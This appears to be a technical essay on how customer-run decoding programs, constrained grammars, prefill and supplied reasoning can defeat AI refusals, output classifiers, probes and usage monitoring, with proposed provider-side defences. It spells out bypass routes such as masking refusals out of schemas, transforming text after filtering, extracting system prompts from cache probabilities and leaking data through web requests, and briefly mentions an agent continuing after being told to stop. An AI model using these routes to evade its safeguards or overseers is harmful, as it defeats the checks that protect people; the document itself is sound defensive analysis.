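Some developers test their models beyond ordinary use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports slightly worse results than Sonnet 4.6 on susceptibility to prefill and to harmful system prompts, even though most other alignment measures improved. General progress in alignment didn't carry over to the case where someone else writes part of the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that in its alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability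 across settings."

Even with the provider's own decoder, a model can refuse often without refusing the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which used biological research prompts, scored models on how well they separated requests they should refuse from those they should answer. Grok 4.20 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on this measure while refusing about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but barely distinguished between the two kinds of request.

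A provider that wanted to let customers run their own decoding programs would instead have to measure how the chance of at least one harmful reply grows with the number of drafts, and how often the model recovers when harmful text appears at various points in the reply. It could also let a search program choose the tokens and test how close it gets to a harmful reply within a customer's normal computing budget.

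### Refusals that depend on reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and they may decide whether to refuse during that stage. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), ordinary chat models decide at the boundary between the user's prompt and the reply. In the four open reasoning models it examined, refusal was more spread out and harder to bypass. OpenAI credits reasoning with helping its models follow safety policies and resist attempts to get around them.

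This helps only if the reasoning is sound. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) found that models given an unsafe start to their reasoning continued it and gave harmful answers, while reasoning from a safer model improved their behaviour. *AdvChain* (2025) describes a "snowball effect", in which a small early error grows as the reasoning continues. Both papers propose training models to correct flawed reasoning, much as Qi and colleagues did with flawed replies. In the first paper, the benefit extended to ordinary prompts with no supplied reasoning.

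Reasoning about safety doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Bach and colleagues gave Qwen 3 8B the start of a harmful reply in 384 tests. Before their extra training, the model explicitly considered safety in 145 tests but produced harmful content in 136 of them. After the training, it explicitly considered safety in 231 tests and answered safely in 196 of them.

In a whole-loop program, the customer's code chooses the reasoning tokens as well as the answer. It could cut the reasoning short, replace it, or generate several versions and keep the most convenient one. OpenAI's tests at low reasoning settings give some idea of how a model behaves with little reasoning, but not how it behaves when the customer has written the reasoning.

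A provider could use its own decoder for the reasoning stage and give the customer control only when the answer begins, so that the customer could not interfere with the model's reasoning about the request. But the customer could still write the beginning of the answer. The customer would also lose the ability to search through different lines of reasoning, which is one of the main attractions of these systems.

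### Protecting safety instructions

Many services also put safety instructions in a system prompt, the standing text at the start of the context. Gim and Zhong's rule that only an administrator may change Symphony's cached instructions would stop one customer from rewriting them for everyone else.

It wouldn't make a program use the instructions. In the published example, the customer's code opens the system prompt's cache and copies it, but Gim and Zhong also describe programs for simple text completion that start with an empty cache file. Because programs can also cut pieces out of cache files, one with permission to read the instructions might be able to keep some and leave out the rest. Pie gives programs similar freedom, since they allocate their own cache and import shared sections by name, according to Gim and colleagues.

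To make the instructions compulsory, the server would have to attach them to every context and reject any forward pass that didn't include them in full. Pie's control layer, which already handles every forward pass, could do this. Customers could still trim their caches, except for the part that holds the instructions. Even then, a program could ignore the refusals that the instructions made more likely.

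Letting every program read the cache could also expose confidential instructions. The cache contains numbers instead of the original text, but a program can run the model from it and receive the full next-token probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the instructions, so a program might be able to reconstruct much of their content. A provider with secrets in its system prompt would need to restrict what programs can do with the cache as well as who can change it.

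## Schemas and grammars that leave no room for a refusal

Closed providers don't let customers choose individual tokens, but some let them rule tokens out by sending a schema or a grammar (a set of rules that defines which strings are valid). Such a schema or grammar is a restricted decoding program. It can reduce the probability of a refusal to zero, even though it can't read the model's probabilities or contact another computer.

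### From grammar to mask

In 2023, customers of closed services couldn't use grammar-constrained decoding. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) explains that the decoder needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step, which OpenAI's interface didn't supply. Providers have since put the constraint software on their own servers, so customers can use it without receiving the probabilities.

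The server first compiles the customer's rules into a form it can check quickly. It then repeats four steps for each token:

1. A parser updates its state, which records where the text so far stands in the grammar.
2. From that state, the server works out the allowed tokens, meaning those that leave at least one way to finish the text validly.
3. The server masks all other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity.
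4. Softmax spreads the whole probability over the tokens that remain, and the decoder samples as usual.

The last two steps amount to this formula, which Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give in slightly different notation:

$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\, m(x_i)}{\sum_t p(t \mid x_{<i})\, m(t)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's own probability for a token, $x_{<i}$ is the text so far, and $m$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum (renormalisation) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

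Most of the engineering difficulty is in the second step, because a parser works with whole units such as words and brackets, while a model's token may cover part of a unit or several units. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in such systems. Constraint software therefore also keeps a lexer state, which tracks progress inside an unfinished unit. If the only permitted words are "approve" and "deny" and the model has produced "den", the parser has not yet received a complete word, but the lexer state rules out everything except "y".

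Suppose an insurer asks a model to decide a claim that is missing a page, and supplies a schema whose single field allows only "approve" or "deny". At the start of the field, the model gives a probability of 0.97 to the opening of "I cannot tell", 0.02 to "approve" and 0.01 to "deny". The mask removes the first option, and renormalisation turns the other two into 0.667 and 0.333. The insurer's software receives a valid "approve" two times out of three, with no sign that the model gave another answer a much higher probability. The result would be the same if the probability of "I cannot tell" were 0.9997, as long as "approve" stayed twice as likely as "deny".

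Training can make a refusal almost certain, but it can only change $p$, the probability the model assigns. If the grammar has no way to express a refusal, the mask multiplies that probability by zero. Researchers have shown that output constraints can defeat refusal training in deployed services.

Many schemas accidentally leave room for a refusal. If a field accepts any text, the model can write its refusal there, although the customer's software may then store it as a product description or summary. Lists of fixed values and strict patterns remove that room, and they can also block behaviour that nobody meant to forbid. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) describes a finding by Li and colleagues that a JSON schema stopped open models from calling tools at all, because the compiled schema never allowed the bracket that opens a tool call.

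### Exits outside the schema

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a refusal override the customer's schema. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, said that the model could still refuse an unsafe request. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, explains that a refusal doesn't necessarily follow the schema, so the response carries it in a separate field called "refusal", which the customer's software can check before using the answer. If OpenAI's content filter interrupts a reply in the simpler JSON mode, the response gives a different reason for stopping, and the JSON may be incomplete.

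Anthropic released its version of structured outputs as a beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Under the rules in Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal has the same stop reason as a streaming classifier's intervention, and the customer pays for the tokens generated. The output may not match the schema because the refusal message takes precedence over it. A classifier works outside the grammar, so the customer's schema can't block its decision.

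Anthropic also leaves the model's reasoning unconstrained. The grammar applies to the final answer and resets between sections of the response, so a model can decide that it should refuse before the schema takes effect. This helps only if the model still has a way to refuse when the answer begins.

The two companies' guides mainly describe what the customer receives, so it is less clear how their servers recognise a refusal. A server could add a hidden alternative to every grammar, allowing either the customer's format or a refusal, or it could let a classifier decide. Both designs depend on the provider's software running the decoder and assembling the response. A customer's program that controlled the whole decoding loop would do both itself and could discard a refusal, so the provider would need a way to stop generation without relying on that program.

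Both companies' refusal mechanisms cover unsafe requests. The insurer's request is harmless, so neither is likely to help with the missing page. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may invent an answer when the input doesn't fit. It advises customers to tell the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. The insurer would also need to add a third value, such as "unclear", to its schema.

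### Grammars for custom tools

With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI began accepting grammars as well as schemas. The grammars apply to custom tools, which take plain text from the model instead of JSON. The customer writes the grammar as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) or in Lark, a notation for context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as program code. OpenAI enforces the grammar with LLGuidance, the library Microsoft developed from AICI.

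A demonstration in OpenAI's guide shows how a grammar can exclude the right answer to a harmless request. OpenAI asks GPT-5 for a database query that returns the five most recent orders per customer. The supplied grammar permits a list of columns, two filters, a sort by date and a limit on the number of rows, but no way to group orders by customer. GPT-5 produced a valid query that returns the five most recent orders in total. The guide presents this as a success because the query uses the correct dialect, and the output contains no warning that the query answers a different question.

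According to OpenAI's current documentation, grammars cannot use several features of Lark, including lookarounds (patterns that depend on neighbouring text), templates, terminal priorities and most imports. The service may also reject a grammar that is too complex. Customers still have a great deal of control over what the tool can receive.

The grammar constrains only the text sent to the tool. By default, the model decides whether to call the tool, so it can decline in an ordinary message. OpenAI also lets customers require a tool call. The model then can't decline in an ordinary message, so the server has to provide another way to refuse. Newer Claude models don't accept forced calls, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

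### A permitted refusal can still become unlikely

Adding a refusal option to the grammar lets the model refuse, but it may do so far less often than it would without the grammar. For example, a schema might require the output to begin with either an "answer" field or an "unable" field. Suppose that, without the schema, the model's probabilities for some request are 0.90 for refusing in ordinary prose, 0.06 for starting "answer" and 0.04 for starting "unable". It would then refuse 94% of the time. With the prose masked, it starts "answer" 60% of the time. The mask removes the prose refusals, which held most of the probability of refusing, and renormalisation divides that probability between the two fields in proportion to their original probabilities.

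Masking also distorts the choice among valid outputs. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar that permits only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that begin with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the probabilities for a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Each of the 17 valid strings should then have a probability of 1/17. A masking decoder allows both digits at the first step and picks 0 half the time, after which only 00000 is possible, so that string gets a probability of 1/2.

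The distortion can make a model break instructions it would otherwise follow. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90% of the time without the grammar but only 30% of the time with it, because the decoder kept starting with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the decoder committing to an opening even when the most probable texts with that opening are invalid.

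To sample without this distortion, the decoder would need to weight each allowed token by the chance that the model, continuing freely, would finish with a valid string:

$$q^*(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\, c(x_{\leq i})$$

Here $c$ is that chance. Plain masking treats $c$ as 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing $c$ exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues estimate $c$ by sampling repeatedly and recording how much probability each opening lost to invalid text, so the results get closer to the correct distribution over many attempts. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict $c$ from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, measured by KL divergence. It took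 at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

The training used 1,000 free completions for each grammar, which is reasonable for a grammar in constant use but a lot of computation for one that a customer sends once. More importantly for safety, none of these corrections can bring back a refusal that the grammar excludes, because they only reproduce the model's distribution among valid outputs. In the insurer's case, a perfectly corrected decoder would still return only "approve" or "deny".

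Lee measured how often small models decline when given a way to do so. The models had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. For 200 of the test questions, the correct tool was missing from the list, so "None" was the right answer. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters answered in three ways: freely, with output cut off after the first line, and with the same cutoff plus a grammar that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". Lee ran the test in English and Korean, using the same prompt for all three methods.

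In four of the six combinations of model and language, models were clearly worse at declining when their answers were constrained than when they answered freely, by as much as 29.5 percentage points. They were clearly better in none. For the smallest model in English, adding the grammar to the one-line limit cut correct "None" answers from 59.0% to 35.5%. It also raised correct choices from 16.5% to 43.0% on questions that did need a tool, so a company that measured only tool selection would see a large improvement and miss the drop in correct "None" answers.

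The grammar did turn 698 wrong answers into correct "None" answers, but in 545 of those cases the model had previously given no readable answer. Lee concludes that the constraint repaired the format of the output without improving the model's judgment. The amount of probability the mask removed from the first token strongly predicted the per-question penalty when it was above about 48%, but did not predict it below that level.

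Lee's results show that including an option to decline in the grammar can't be assumed to preserve a model's willingness to decline. They may not fully apply to harmful requests sent to leading commercial models, because declining to use a weather tool is different from refusing a harmful request, and those models are much larger and have more training with structured formats. The results also suggest that providers could measure how much probability the mask removes at the start of an answer, which would be easy because their servers already have the figures. If the mask removes most of it, the server could send the request for closer checking. Many alerts would be false alarms, because the mask also removes most of the probability when a model would otherwise open with a friendly sentence before its JSON.

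### Checking schemas and their output

A provider that checks only the prompt misses any text the customer puts in the schema. OpenAI allows up to 120,000 characters of field names, fixed values and other strings in a schema, and Anthropic automatically gives the model an extra system prompt that explains the expected format. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats field names as a place for instructions and compares models' performance on school mathematics when instructions appear in different places. An input classifier should therefore receive the schema together with the prompt. Under Anthropic's safeguards, a schema field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may already trigger a refusal.

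Grammars are harder to inspect than prose because they describe sets of strings, so a reviewer has to work out what they permit. The provider can easily check whether a grammar accepts any of a few standard refusals by running them through the parser. But grammars for a date, a database query or a choice between two decisions would all fail this check, so a provider that rejected every grammar that failed would block much legitimate use. The check is more useful for identifying requests where the model must have a way to refuse outside the grammar.

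Providers already refuse many schemas, mainly because some are slow to compile. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the JSON Schema standard. The OpenAI and Anthropic guides set noticeably different limits:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Accepted | Rejected |
| Minimum and maximum values for numbers | Accepted | Rejected |
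| Optional fields | Every field required, though a value can be null | Up to 24 |
| Main size limits | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 16 fields with alternative types, 20 strict tools, 180 seconds to compile |

These limits protect the servers, including from customers who try to slow them down with grammars that take a lot of compute, but they have little to do with what an output means. In *ExtractBench*, none of the providers produced valid output for a 369-field schema for company filings. The insurer's two-value field would pass every limit in the table. A provider could add a safety rule, such as requiring every list of values to include "unable to answer". Customers would then have to change software that expects only the original values, and the model might still choose the new value less often than it should.

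An exit outside the schema avoids that problem because the customer's format stays the same. But if the model can leave only at the start, it cannot refuse when it recognises the harm halfway through. If it can leave at any point, the customer may receive half of a JSON object and have to handle the error. The model also needs training to use the exit from inside a structured answer, where an ordinary refusal sentence would not fit.

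A classifier that examines the completed output doesn't depend on the model producing a refusal. It can assess the output even if the model gave it a low probability before the constraints were applied. But structured output often means little on its own. "Approve" could be a decision about an insurance claim or about something dangerous, and a list of numbers may make sense only with its field names. The classifier therefore needs the prompt, the schema and the output, and it has to decide before the customer's software acts on the answer.

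## Output filters when a customer's program handles the text first

A classifier can stop a harmful reply even when the model fails to refuse. Normally, the provider generates, checks and delivers the text, so the classifier receives the same text as the customer, and the server can hold each piece back until it has been checked. When a decoding program takes over delivery, the provider can no longer assume that the customer receives the same text that was checked, or receives it only after the check.

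### The filter in ordinary service

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filter. One classifier checks prompts and another checks replies. Both were trained on examples that a separate model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. After every token, the reply classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the server stops sending text if the estimate passes a threshold.

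This estimate is hard to make early in a reply because harmful replies often start with harmless sentences. Training first used each token's score separately, then gradually shifted to the highest score so far. This matches how the filter operates, because a later low score can't undo a stop.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter by finding a single strategy that would produce detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours and submitted 113 reports, but none described a strategy that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A later version, built for chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of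 running the model. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attacks of kinds it had not been trained on, while refusal training alone blocked 14%.

In one report that seemed to show a complete bypass of the prototype, the classifier had correctly flagged the text, but a server error then let up to 128 more tokens through. An output filter therefore works only if the server stops sending text once the classifier flags it.

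### Checking the reply together with the prompt

Further testing showed that some harmful requests got past the prompt classifier when split into fragments, and that some replies looked harmless to a classifier that didn't have the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues fixed much of this with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so they added a first stage that needs less. In the final version, the first-stage probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which gave the probe's score slightly more weight than the classifier model's.

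| System | Compute, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

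The compute column shows each filter's compute use relative to the other filters, not to the model they protect. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The saving in compute is large, but the evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker because the counts are so small. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts; at the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found one or two. The questions and bounties also changed between rounds. No one found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find such strategies against the version with two classifier models, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

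In all these tests, people sent prompts and received replies that Anthropic's software had assembled. The results are good evidence about ordinary service, but they don't measure what happens when the attacker's code handles the text before the filter does.

### What a program changes

A program that picks its own tokens, as in Pie, has each token before any classifier can process it. The program can then reorder the text, rewrite it, combine it with other text or send only part of it. An output filter usually runs at the end, so it receives only what the program sends.

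Programs that search also generate a lot of text that never leaves the server. Suppose a program writes 100 harmless drafts and sends the best one, and the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless drafts. If the errors are independent, there is a 4.9% chance that it flags at least one of them. The provider must decide whether a flag should end the draft or the whole program. Ending only the draft does little harm to an honest customer, but it lets a hostile one learn what the filter stops and keep searching. Ending the whole program can waste a long search because of one false flag.

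A reasonable compromise would be to stop a draft at its first flag and the whole program at the third. If the filter's errors were independent, the harmless program above would reach three flags only about once in 50,000 runs. But real errors would cluster, because all the drafts answer the same question. A toxicologist whose subject puts drafts close to the filter's threshold might reach the limit regularly.

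Customer programs also make prompts and replies harder to tell apart. Pie passes tokens to the model through the same functions whether the customer wrote them or the model suggested them. A filter that treats prompts and replies differently would need another way to distinguish them, or would have to apply its stricter rule to both.

### Checking tokens on the way into the model

Pie's control layer, which handles every forward pass, could copy the tokens to a classifier before the program can disguise any text it got from the model. The classifier would also receive the customer's instructions, which matters because the prompt classifier accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks in Anthropic's first system. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with refusal training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier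 added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

A customer's program can send out a reply's last token without returning it to the model. It can also learn something from the probabilities alone. If the answer to a question is yes or no, the program can read it from the first set of probabilities. The server would therefore have to check the text so far before releasing the next probabilities, instead of waiting to see which token the program picks.

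The server would also have to work out what the text so far is. According to Gim and colleagues, a program can hide individual tokens from a forward pass by masking them or leaving out their part of the cache. The sequence of tokens that arrived may therefore differ from the one the model processes, so the server would have to track which tokens are visible in each pass.

If a program sends only one draft in 20, a classifier that checks every draft has to read about 20 times as much reply text as one that checks only what the program sends. Checking every draft would also produce false alarms for some legitimate businesses. For example, a company that uses the model to label abusive posts has to put those posts through it, even though the only output is a label.

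### Checking text on the way out

A filter that checks only the program's final output skips discarded drafts, so it uses less compute and doesn't penalize customers for text that nobody receives. It can also examine as a whole any text that the program has assembled from separate forward passes, which no check inside the model could do.

The main weakness of an output filter is that the customer's program may have changed the text beyond recognition before the filter sees it. Anthropic's experience with exchange classifiers suggests that giving the filter more context would help. But the program may have made hundreds of forward passes, and understanding its output may require seeing both those passes and the program's code. Sending all of that to a classifier with every message would be expensive.

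Checking in batches also delays the reply. At the speed Pie reached with its largest test model, waiting for 16 tokens before each check would delay the first word by about a second.

### Checking the model's activations

A probe can score the text during the forward pass, so the server can have a result before it gives the program the next probabilities. The scoring takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Probes and classifier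 models also tend to make different mistakes, which is why combining them works well.

Google DeepMind's results show how much a probe's accuracy depends on the kind of text. Kramár and colleagues found that their chosen probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
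| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did well on attacks in long prompts because it averages its score over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. A simpler probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of those attacks, because a few harmful tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison was large.

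Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They also studied only prompts, so their results support using probes to check what a customer's program feeds into the model more than to check what the model writes.

Reflection AI, a developer of language models, has tested probes on both. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, built for the company's 501-billion-parameter Beam model. The probe keeps a small memory that it updates after every token, so each score also reflects the earlier text. Its training labels covered more than a million separate passages instead of whole conversations, so that the score could rise at a harmful request and fall if the model refused.

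The researchers set the probe to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set that included many difficult cases. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. On isolated requests, text classifiers did better than the probe when the permitted rate of false alarms was low.

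They also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had already made against Beam. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The agent got no feedback from the probe when it made these attacks, but a customer's program might get some by observing when the server stops it.

The serving tests come closest to what a system like Pie would need, because the client released each token only after its score arrived. Beam ran on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the throughput loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without monitoring. The probe needs little computation, but waiting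 for its scores adds delay and running it takes up GPU capacity.

With a decoding program, the server would withhold the next-token probabilities instead of the token. A probe with a running memory, like Reflection AI's, is designed for one continuous text, but a Pie program can copy its cache and continue in several directions. The server would need to copy the probe's memory along with the cache, or each new branch would start without the probe's record of the earlier text. When a program removes part of the cache, the probe's memory would also have to change to match. These papers don't test probes under such conditions, so their error rates may not apply.

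Developers seem to treat probes as a first stage rather than a complete filter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and people.

### Can a filter judge text that someone has transformed?

Better classifiers can't completely solve the problem at the exit. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that reversible changes to a text don't remove its meaning for someone who can undo them. A filter that judges meaning should therefore treat the original and the transformed version alike. Their proof goes as follows:

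1. Suppose a filter allows some texts of up to $n$ tokens and blocks others.
2. Choose equally many blocked and allowed texts and match them in pairs. Swapping a blocked text for its partner is a reversible transformation.
3. A model that follows instructions well enough could produce the allowed partner in place of the blocked text.
4. A recipient who knows the pairs can recover the blocked text, so the filter should have blocked the partner too.

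This contradicts the assumption that the filter allowed the partner. If $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all texts of up to $n$ tokens and $P$ is the set of permitted ones, the only consistent possibilities are

$$P = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

The filter must block everything or allow everything.

The proof is valid, but it uses an extreme standard: it counts a text as forbidden if the recipient might know how to turn it into something forbidden. By that standard any word could be forbidden, since two people can agree that it stands for any other. An imperfect filter can still make harmful help rarer and harder to get.

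The pairs in the proof can also be arbitrary, which makes them less useful in practice. If a short greeting stands for a long technical document, the recipient needs a key that already contains the document. To learn something new, the recipient needs a general rule that works on texts nobody has seen before. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to use such a rule. Its output may look odd, and a filter can reject text it can't interpret, although that would also block some legitimate data.

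In ordinary service, concealment has another drawback, because the model has to transform the text itself and often does it badly. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% and 49% under two methods of disguising the exchange.

With a decoding program, the model can write ordinary text at full ability, and the customer's code can then transform it without errors. Glukhov and colleagues expected code tools to have a similar effect. A decoding program makes it easy to satisfy the least realistic assumption in their proof, that the transformation works reliably.

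This also strengthens the case for checking inside the model. If the program transforms the text, the model has to process the plain version first, and a probe can score it there. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only filters that judge the output text. A customer could still ask the model to write in disguised form from the start, but would then lose accuracy again. How well probes recognise the meaning of such text would have to be tested, and the high miss rate on rewritten attacks in Google DeepMind's tests is a reason for caution.

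Filtering is harder when, as Glukhov and colleagues describe, a user builds something harmful from parts that are harmless on their own. If the user requests the parts in separate contexts and combines them elsewhere, there may be nothing for a filter to detect. A provider that runs the customer's program can at least examine all the program's forward passes together, but it can't do this for work spread across several accounts or companies. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

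Reading the customer's code in advance wouldn't reliably show what it will do to the text either. Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues apply to censorship, shows that no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but predicting what a program will do is still hard in practice, as malware researchers have found for decades.

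A more dependable option is to limit how much a program can send. If it may return only one of 16 fixed labels, each reply carries at most four bits of information, even if the program uses the labels as a secret code. This limit would suit a customer who sorts support tickets, but not one who wants the model to write.

### Every route out must pass a check

The computer security principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to whatever it protects. A filter on messages to the customer is therefore not enough if a decoding program can send the same text somewhere else. Gim and colleagues' Pie system gives programs at least four relevant routes for sending text.

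| Route | What could leave | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the customer | Any text or data | A classifier reads the message before the server sends it |
| Web request | Data in the request or in the address itself | The server allows only approved addresses and checks what the program sends |
| Message to another program | Any text or data | The receiving program is subject to the same checks |
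| Exported KV cache | Text in processed form | The probe's memory and any earlier flags stay attached to the cache |

A request that only fetches a web page can also leak information, because the address can carry data to whoever runs the website. In October 2026, Anthropic closed one such route in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. The tool that fetches web pages now accepts only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result, and rejects those that appear only in Claude's own output. Anthropic says this reduces the risk of data leaking out.

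On the same day, Anthropic extended customers' existing lists of permitted hosts, which had restricted an agent's sandbox but not its web search and web fetch tools, to cover those two tools. Later that month, Anthropic told customers that addresses reached through a redirect must pass the lists of permitted and blocked domains. These restrictions covered a fixed set of tools that Anthropic had built itself. A system that runs customers' own code has more combinations to consider. Even with a list of approved addresses, a program can convey a little information by choosing which one to contact.

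A program might also send a message while the server is still scoring the forward pass that produced it. To prevent this, the server could hold every outgoing message or request until it has the scores for all earlier passes. Pie's control layer already handles both kinds of call, so it is the obvious place to hold them. The wait would be short for a probe and longer for the few cases that go on to a classifier model.

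When a classifier interrupts an ordinary stream, the server sends nothing more. But a decoding program that loses access to the model keeps running, and it may still hold unsent text from before the flag. The server would have to block the program's messages, web requests and cache exports at the same moment as its forward passes. The server would also have to notify the customer of the stop directly, since the program could leave that message out.

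A provider can simplify its output filter by giving customers' programs fewer ways to send text out. AICI gives controllers no network access, so a filter would mainly have to cover the reply itself. Removing Pie's network functions would also simplify the filter, but agents would lose much of the speed they gain from those functions.

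## Logs, account enforcement and watermarks

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss misuse spread over many. Providers therefore also analyse stored traffic, act against accounts that break their rules, and mark generated text so that people can recognise it later. A decoding program makes all three harder, because the provider no longer controls how the model's output becomes the customer's text.

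### What monitoring looks for

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says one reason to store prompts and replies is that an attacker may send a long run of near-identical prompts, hoping that one will get through. Each prompt might pass for an ordinary borderline question, but hundreds of them from one account are hard to explain innocently. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger operation, aimed at about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

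Finding such an operation also requires linking activity across accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, so a provider can't detect it by checking each interaction and discarding the data immediately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar case and adds the problem of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, which can happen without a malicious customer.

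Providers can then restrict or ban the accounts involved. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its figure for the previous six months was 1.45 million. More misuse, better detection or a wave of fake sign-ups could explain the rise. People can't investigate most cases by hand at this scale, so enforcement depends heavily on automated analysis of the records.

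### One launch, many attempts

On an ordinary service, each request usually produces one reply, and the provider can log the two together, so hundreds of attempts leave hundreds of pairs in the log. A decoding program can make the same attempts in a single run and send the customer one short message at the end. A monitor that counts requests and reads replies would then detect only one of each.

The run may not have a clear prompt either. In the system Gim and colleagues built, text for the model can come from launch arguments, later messages, web pages or other programs.

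Tool use also becomes harder to follow. On an ordinary service, an agent's tool requests and their results pass through the provider's server, so the provider can log both. A Pie program can call the tool directly and pass only part of the result to the model. Each agent in one of the Yale tests had 32 external interactions, so a log of prompts and replies could have a large gap.

To investigate a run properly, a provider would need four kinds of record:

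| Record | Contents | What would be missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The code, launch arguments and account | How the customer intended to use the model |
| Model calls | The tokens in each forward pass, their positions and the earlier text available to the model | What the model was working on |
| Chosen and discarded tokens | Every draft, including abandoned ones | Failed attempts and rejected answers |
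| Messages in and out | Exchanges with the customer, websites and other programs, plus exported caches | Where text came from and who received it |

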